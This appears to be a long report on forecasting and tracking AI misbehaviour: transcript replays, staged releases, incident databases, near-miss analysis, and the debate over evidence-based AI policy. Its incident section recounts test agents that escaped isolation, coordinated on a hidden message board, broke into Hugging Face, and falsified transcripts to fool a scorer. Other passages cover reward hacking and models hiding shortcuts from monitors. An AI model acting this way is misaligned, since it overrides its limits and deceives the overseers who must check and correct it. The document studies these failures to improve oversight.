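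Both methods can predict whether a new model will produce more or less of a certain kind of forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the replays were right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

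It is harder to predict the rates themselves. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

*Cases per 100,000 replies*

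The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor was almost exactly right. The replays also suggested that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often, but it did so about 20% more often. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

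Over three releases, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The replays were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning in those cases, but they don't know in advance which cases they will be.

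The team finalised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and later corrected some errors in the data it used for comparison. It thinks most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the software used for the replays and the real ChatGPT. If the two had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference. If so, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better. OpenAI can show this by publishing them before release.

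Replays also seem to solve much of the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. In that experiment, though, it was continuing its own conversations, whereas a developer forecasting a new model's behavior has to use conversations with an older one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained detectable even after another model rewrote up to nine of the most recent messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI does. This should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

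Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may need files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. They tested this on coding work by OpenAI's own staff. A third model, used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

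Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The team tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Such forecasts are too unreliable to base a release decision on, but they could give outsiders a rough check on a developer's own figures.

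Replays with the GPT-4o update would probably have produced many flattering responses before its release, but someone would still have had to look for the flattery or notice it. OpenAI's automated search for new problems would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the team ran the search only in hindsight.

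Each replay contains only one new reply, so it also can't show how a person and a model influence each other over a long conversation. Old conversations contain few of the tasks that people will attempt only once a more capable model is available, and few opportunities for serious harm, so researchers still need invented scenarios. These can be made more realistic too. Ivanov says models could not distinguish the scenarios in his LURE tests, which look for scheming, from production data.

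### Releasing a model to a few people first

Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group. Bengio and colleagues note that this gives developers more options if they discover misuse or unexpected harm. Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and a fault seriously affects one user in 100,000 each week. The fault would affect about 5,000 people in the first week of a full release, but only about 50 if the model were released to 1% of users. Fifty cases should be enough to reveal the fault, provided the developer can recognise them.

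OpenAI had already tried the GPT-4o update on a small group, and sycophancy was common enough to show up there. The trial missed it because OpenAI relied on overall measures of what users liked. OpenAI could also have had reviewers read a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version wrote them. If 5% of the old version's replies and 20% of the new version's were sycophantic, 100 replies from each would probably have been enough to show the difference. Reviewers would have had to know to count sycophancy, but OpenAI's testers had at least given the company a reason to look more closely.

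Test results also depend on who gets the model first. Volunteers in an alpha test may be more enthusiastic or technically skilled than most users, and few of them will be trying to misuse the model. A developer can avoid some of this bias by choosing people at random, as in an A/B test. Even then, a one-week test with 5 million people cannot reveal a dependence on the model that takes months to develop, though it can reveal a common fault in the model's replies.

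## What do incidents and near misses reveal that tests did not?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents could attack vulnerable software, to measure how dangerous its models might be. Some of the agents left their practice targets and did some damage by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use.

### Six weeks of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's production systems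 and obtained credentials and some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem, according to its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Kept the experiments running |
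| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert led responders to signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

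The June responders had seen agents using the internal service as a message board. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July 5 alert did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI later found that agents in other experiments had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on two days in May. It has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack, but anyone who had known about both the credentials and the message board would have had good reason to worry.

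People disagree about why OpenAI carried on. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications of what the agents were doing. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) blames ordinary failures of management and safeguards, and argues that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from the company's decisions. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time.

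These explanations are compatible, since a company in a hurry is also less likely to work out what a strange alert means. Nearly all the public evidence comes from a few documents by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries and may be able to obtain emails and other records that are not public.

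### What the investigators established

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned in six days at the company. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

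OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some persuaded agents with little computing budget left to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A test of one agent working alone could not have revealed how the agents behaved as a group.

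The investigators also corrected an early explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test. In fact, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the attack gained the agents nothing. If OpenAI had accepted the early explanation, it might have focused on hiding the solutions, which would not have removed the agents' main motive.

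Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that had been solved before. Even without understanding everything else about the attack, OpenAI could remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

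Some of the evidence was false because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one action while they took another. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. But a subtle falsification would be designed to be hard to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI to what was going on, and none did.

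The AI agents that did much of the team's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may have made their behaviour look better than it was. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents intended.

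### What OpenAI left out of the inquiry

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, the team could have rerun the test with only solvable tasks, or with no message board, to see whether the agents still misbehaved. Their explanation rests instead on what the agents wrote and the order of events.

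OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings were also out of scope. The agreed period ended on July 13, before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19.

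Shortly before this inquiry began, METR had published a list of what a full inquiry would need, and this one met only some of those requirements.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
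| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could remove any non-public information and could decline to invite the investigators again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data when the first visit proved too short.

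Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that it suppressed bad news within the agreed scope. The bigger problem is that OpenAI helped decide which questions the investigators could ask.

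OpenAI's own account addresses some of the missing questions. The company found that attempts to probe the systems around a task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. This finding is plausible, especially because it reflects badly on OpenAI, but the METR and Redwood team did not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's technical report also leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

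Some experts want the government to investigate instead. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports calls for a new federal agency to do this. The usual precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence without an airline's permission. Such an agency could have chosen its own questions and ordered OpenAI to keep the main model available for experiments in a secure setting.

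### Why incident counts are not rates

In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Several organisations collect such information. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from the public, mostly based on news stories, and groups reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Developers also publish some of the misuse they detect, as Anthropic did with its five biology cases.

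METR has a smaller collection of incidents involving AI agents. Its Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from developers' published safety documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests.

These collections are good for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Even one well-documented case can expose a gap in testing. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a safety-engineering analysis of other failures, describes a model that broke a rule in OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the failure.

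The number of incidents in a database is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without an incident. News coverage also affects the count. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises an OECD study that found growing coverage of subjects such as synthetic media, fraud and child safety, though coverage varied widely between subjects and over time. Xavier treats this coverage as an early warning of what may need attention, not as a full measure of harm.

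Incident reports can easily double while the failure rate halves. Suppose a kind of AI agent does 100 million tasks in one year and fails seriously in 10 of every million. The table compares that year with two possible following years.

| | First year | Next year, with more use | Next year, with more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 400 million | 100 million |
| Serious failures per million tasks | 10 | 5 | 5 |
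| Serious failures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share that anyone reports | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The two versions call for different responses, but someone who saw only the reports could not tell them apart. In the version with more use, each task has become safer but twice as many failures occur, so society may still need to do more about them. In the version with more reporting, failures per task and total failures have both halved. Reports can also fall while the problem gets worse, if journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure.

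Failures inside companies may not appear in these collections. The public knew nothing of the agents' activity at OpenAI in May and June until after the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and colleagues write that at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI have become public since. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a jump after July, even if some had happened earlier.

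Careful developers can also look worse than careless ones. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks. One monitors all of them and reports 20 incidents, while the other monitors a tenth of them and reports five. The second developer reported fewer incidents, but its incident rate among monitored tasks was 2.5 times as high.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The second database lists 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also lists 20% of all incidents, the total is 80 divided by 0.2, or 400. But this assumes that an incident in one database is no more or less likely than any other to be in the second. If both rely on the news, famous incidents will tend to appear in both and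 obscure ones in neither, so the true total will be higher than 400.

To turn counts into rates, developers would have to publish how many tasks their agents did, how many of those tasks they monitored and what they counted as an incident. The definition of an incident may be the hardest to agree on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that there is often no consensus on how to describe the failures of even a single agent or gauge how often they occur.

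### Learning from accidents that almost happened

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Hugging Face attack did some harm, but it was also a near miss. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had far more serious consequences.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a company has 50 near misses a year and one disaster every two years, on average. It would take about a century to record 50 disasters. If a new safeguard halves both rates, near misses will fall to about 25 in the first year, a larger drop than chance would easily produce.

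Near misses are a useful guide to disasters only if both have the same causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones too. But BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Measures that stop people from slipping on stairs don't stop a refinery from exploding. In the same way, a chatbot's invented references are a poor guide to whether agents will attack a company, much worse than an agent's use of a password nobody gave it.

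The aviation industry learned to collect reports of near misses after a crash that might have been avoidable. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

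The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards such as confusing charts and runway layouts. It warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

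People who work at AI companies could use a similar system. Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board weeks before the attack, and a confidential report might have reached someone able to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, which may discourage others from speaking up. Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might make the same mistake. Only a few companies run agents on this scale, and perhaps a dozen employees might know about a particular failure. Even a law that requires companies to report serious incidents may not reveal near misses that managers never hear about.

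### Estimating how close a near miss came

Nuclear engineers estimate how likely each near miss was to become a disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much more serious elsewhere, but the warning did not reach operators at other plants. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted.

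That year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to study such events, which it calls accident precursors. For each one, analysts take the failures that happened as given and estimate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, leading to core damage. They count an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

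Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The second generator works, so nobody is hurt. If that generator fails 5% of the time, and staff would be too slow to restore power in 10% of those cases, the chance of damage to the core was

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Now suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for a year is one reactor-year) analysts find this precursor and two others, which they rate at 0.1% and 0.02%. The estimated accident rate is the sum of these chances divided by the time observed:

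(0.005 + 0.001 + 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.0000062

The precursors give an estimated rate of about one accident in 160,000 reactor-years. If the analysts knew only that there had been no accidents, they could use the rule of three to conclude that the rate was probably below one in 333. The estimate from precursors is much more precise, but its accuracy depends on the figures for the remaining protections. If poor maintenance stopped the first generator, it may have damaged the second as well. Raising the second generator's chance of failure from 5% to 50% makes the estimated accident rate about eight times higher.

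For the Hugging Face attack, this kind of analysis would start with the protections that had already failed. The agents had escaped their isolation, and OpenAI didn't notice the attack until a week after it had faded. It faded because the agents weren't finding what they were looking for and because many of their runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not explain. Some agents also showed restraint. Axios reports that one refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its stolen access.

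An analyst would then need to estimate how likely the agents would have been to do serious damage if they had kept going, or if a destructive action had seemed useful. The investigators could not make this estimate under OpenAI's terms. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a generator fails, but nobody has similar records of how often an AI agent with stolen administrator access destroys something.

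### When the model changes every few months

Precursor analysis works well for reactors partly because they change slowly. The valve problem at Davis-Besse was still relevant to other plants 18 months later. In 18 months, an AI developer may replace its leading model several times.

Developers can measure new near misses quickly because agents do so many tasks. If an agent has 20 near misses in every million tasks and does a million tasks a day, a week's records will contain about 140, provided the monitors catch them. That is enough to estimate the rate with a margin of error of about 17%, so a developer could start a new count with each model instead of relying on counts from older models.

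It is much harder to keep up with how dangerous each near miss is, because a more capable agent might need less time to do damage, or find a way past a safeguard that stopped its predecessor. Suppose a developer has 20 near misses with each of five successive models, and the chance that a near miss turns into serious harm doubles with each model, from 1% for the first to 16% for the fifth. The average across all 100 near misses is 6.2%, well under half the current model's 16%. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last one we get.

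A falling count of near misses can also mislead. If a developer trains its models on the near misses that its monitors detect, the models may learn either to avoid the behaviour or to avoid detection, as Google's model did when it stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Independent checks on a sample of tasks would help distinguish the two.

Some causes of an incident remain after the model is replaced. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared service through which they could communicate, and the company's monitoring was too weak to catch them in time. Warnings also failed to reach the people who could have stopped the tests, much as they did before Three Mile Island. A new model would be tested under the same conditions unless OpenAI changed them.

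## How much evidence should governments wait for before acting?

Evidence-based policy is the idea that governments should choose measures according to the best available research on what works. It grew out of evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s whose supporters wanted doctors to rely less on habit and authority. They ranked kinds of evidence by how well they guard against error. Reviews that combine several randomized trials usually come first, followed by single trials, studies that only observe patients, reports of individual cases, and expert opinion.

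Doctors had good reason to want such a ranking. In the 1980s, many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large randomized trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but that predicted survival poorly.

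Little of the evidence about catastrophic AI risks would rank highly by this standard. Researchers have run a few randomized trials, such as the laboratory trial with novices, but no trial can measure how often AI will cause a catastrophe. To estimate that, governments have to rely on experiments in artificial settings, near misses and expert judgement.

Even a good trial may not settle what will happen elsewhere, as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argued in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or larger classes in schools that already had room for the extra classes, and those in smaller classes did better on tests. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 without clearly getting the same benefit. It had to hire thousands of teachers quickly, many of them not fully qualified, and schools gave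 up other rooms to make space.

A trial shows that a measure worked somewhere. Cartwright and Hardie argue that to predict whether it will work in a new place, a government also needs to know how the measure produces its effect and what other conditions it requires. The same caution applies to evidence about AI, whether alarming or reassuring. A finding that novices got little help from 2025 models may not hold for trained biologists, and a safeguard that works on a developer's own servers may be useless once anyone can download the model.

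### The fight over SB 1047

Calls for evidence-based AI policy became much more common in 2024, during a fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have required any developer that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of its own choosing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that it would also have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled.

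The bill divided the AI industry. *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters, and OpenAI, Meta and the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi among its opponents. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote the letter in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

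Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for high-risk work.

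Newsom's objection to the design of SB 1047 is easier to assess than his objection about evidence, because a legislature could fix the design by changing which models the bill covers. But he did not say what an empirical analysis would have to find before he would sign a similar bill, so its supporters could not know how much evidence was enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he said that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions and that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public.

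Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help develop the analysis he wanted. The resulting document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), begins from the evidence dilemma.

### The case for evidence first

In late 2024, Li, Rishi Bommasani and 15 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" measures against it. Bommasani, Li and a larger group developed the position in 2025. They point out that economic policy has long relied on theory and forecasts as well as data, and they don't ask for randomized trials of everything. They want governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also want governments to help produce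 the missing evidence, and they acknowledge that industries have used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing.

One argument for waiting, made by Bengio and colleagues, is that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. For example, several governments decided which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it do more computing while it answers, which training thresholds don't count. A government that had waited would have known this before setting its rules.

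Waiting carries its own risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk. Major laws typically take years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month. Waiting also doesn't preserve the status quo, because people keep adopting AI in the meantime. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

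Ideally, nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe, according to a 2024 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI. A government that insists on seeing the harm itself will act too late to prevent it. Supporters of evidence-based policy therefore have to accept some indirect evidence, such as results from tests of dangerous capabilities, and decide how strong it must be.

### Doubt as a way to delay

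Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. For example, a model's openly prejudiced statements are easier to find than subtler biases in how it associates ideas.

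A good record can also create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 successful missions, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, even that record was compatible with a failure rate of about 12% per flight.

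They argue from history that industries facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it. They present three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from the letter about SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

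The tobacco comparison fits AI only partly. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded, from many studies of smokers, that smoking caused lung cancer in men. People who called for more evidence were disputing a danger that researchers had already measured. In 2024 nobody had measured an AI catastrophe, so Lofgren's statement about mass casualties was broadly true, whether or not her conclusion was right.

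Fossil fuels are a closer match to AI, because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could observe it. But they could calculate the warming effect of carbon dioxide from well-tested physics, and no theory of comparable quality predicts how likely AI systems are to escape human control. The comparison is better for biological misuse, since researchers understand how an attack could happen and can test some of the steps.

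Protecting the ozone layer may be the best precedent for acting on a prediction. In 1974, chemists predicted that chemicals used in spray cans would destroy ozone. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The chemists had a specific mechanism that others could check in a laboratory, and manufacturers could replace the sprays fairly cheaply. A government considering an AI rule could ask whether there is either a testable mechanism for the predicted harm or a fairly cheap substitute for what the rule would restrict.

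AI companies also behave differently from tobacco companies, which publicly denied the danger. Hiscott (2025) notes in *Smokescreen* that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the risks of their own products. A cynical explanation, she adds, is that they may want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. Industry influence on research is a concern either way. She cites a study of a few prestigious universities that found 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies.

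Choosing historical cases in which the danger turned out to be real is also misleading, because they make every call for delay look foolish. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an opposing example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. We therefore can't tell from history alone whether a new warning deserves action. History much better supports the narrower claim that governments shouldn't leave companies in charge of the evidence about their own products.

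Casper and colleagues draw their main conclusion from that narrower claim. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce information. They propose 15 goals for such rules, including registering models and reporting incidents.

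They consider the objection that process rules could lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information from those rules persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This reply is convincing, and Bommasani's group also favours rules that produce evidence. The two groups disagree mainly about whether governments should restrict AI before that evidence arrives.

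But collecting information first may take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raises this objection to the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to write stronger ones. Amodei also thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away. If he is right, legislators might still be debating the stronger laws when they are needed.

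### Preparing for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't base AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters have neither past cases nor known rules from which to work out the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. People also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be, and about whether some policies would raise or lower the risk.

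Compromise doesn't necessarily help, because a defence against one danger can increase another. Letting only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI may make sense if the main danger is a superintelligent system that escapes control, but it makes things worse if the main danger is people using AI to gain power over others. Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of such restrictions, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

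In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities. Much of resilience consists of "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens with AI. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would make a biological attack harder whether the attacker had learned the method from an AI model, a textbook or a university course.

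Resilience is attractive because it requires less agreement about the future, but governments still have to choose what to prepare for. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this example to argue for planning across many scenarios. They note that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Such a system can't easily include risks that nobody can estimate.

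Mengesha and colleagues asked which government abilities would be useful in a range of AI crises, such as attacks on computer systems or a loss of control over a model. They compared several ways of choosing, including a no-regret rule and one that considered only the worst cases. Much the same abilities ranked highest under most of the rules, including getting institutions to act quickly and co-ordinating with other countries. A government might therefore be able to start preparing before people agree on how much risk to accept. However, this was a small pilot in which the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities and assigned the scores itself. The ranking also changed when the team counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright.

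Resilience can also fail when a harm spreads faster than people can respond, or when it is too large to recover from. Resilience requires many agencies and businesses to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect it partly because they are bad at this kind of ordinary work. A government could reasonably invest in resilience and still restrict a few especially dangerous capabilities.

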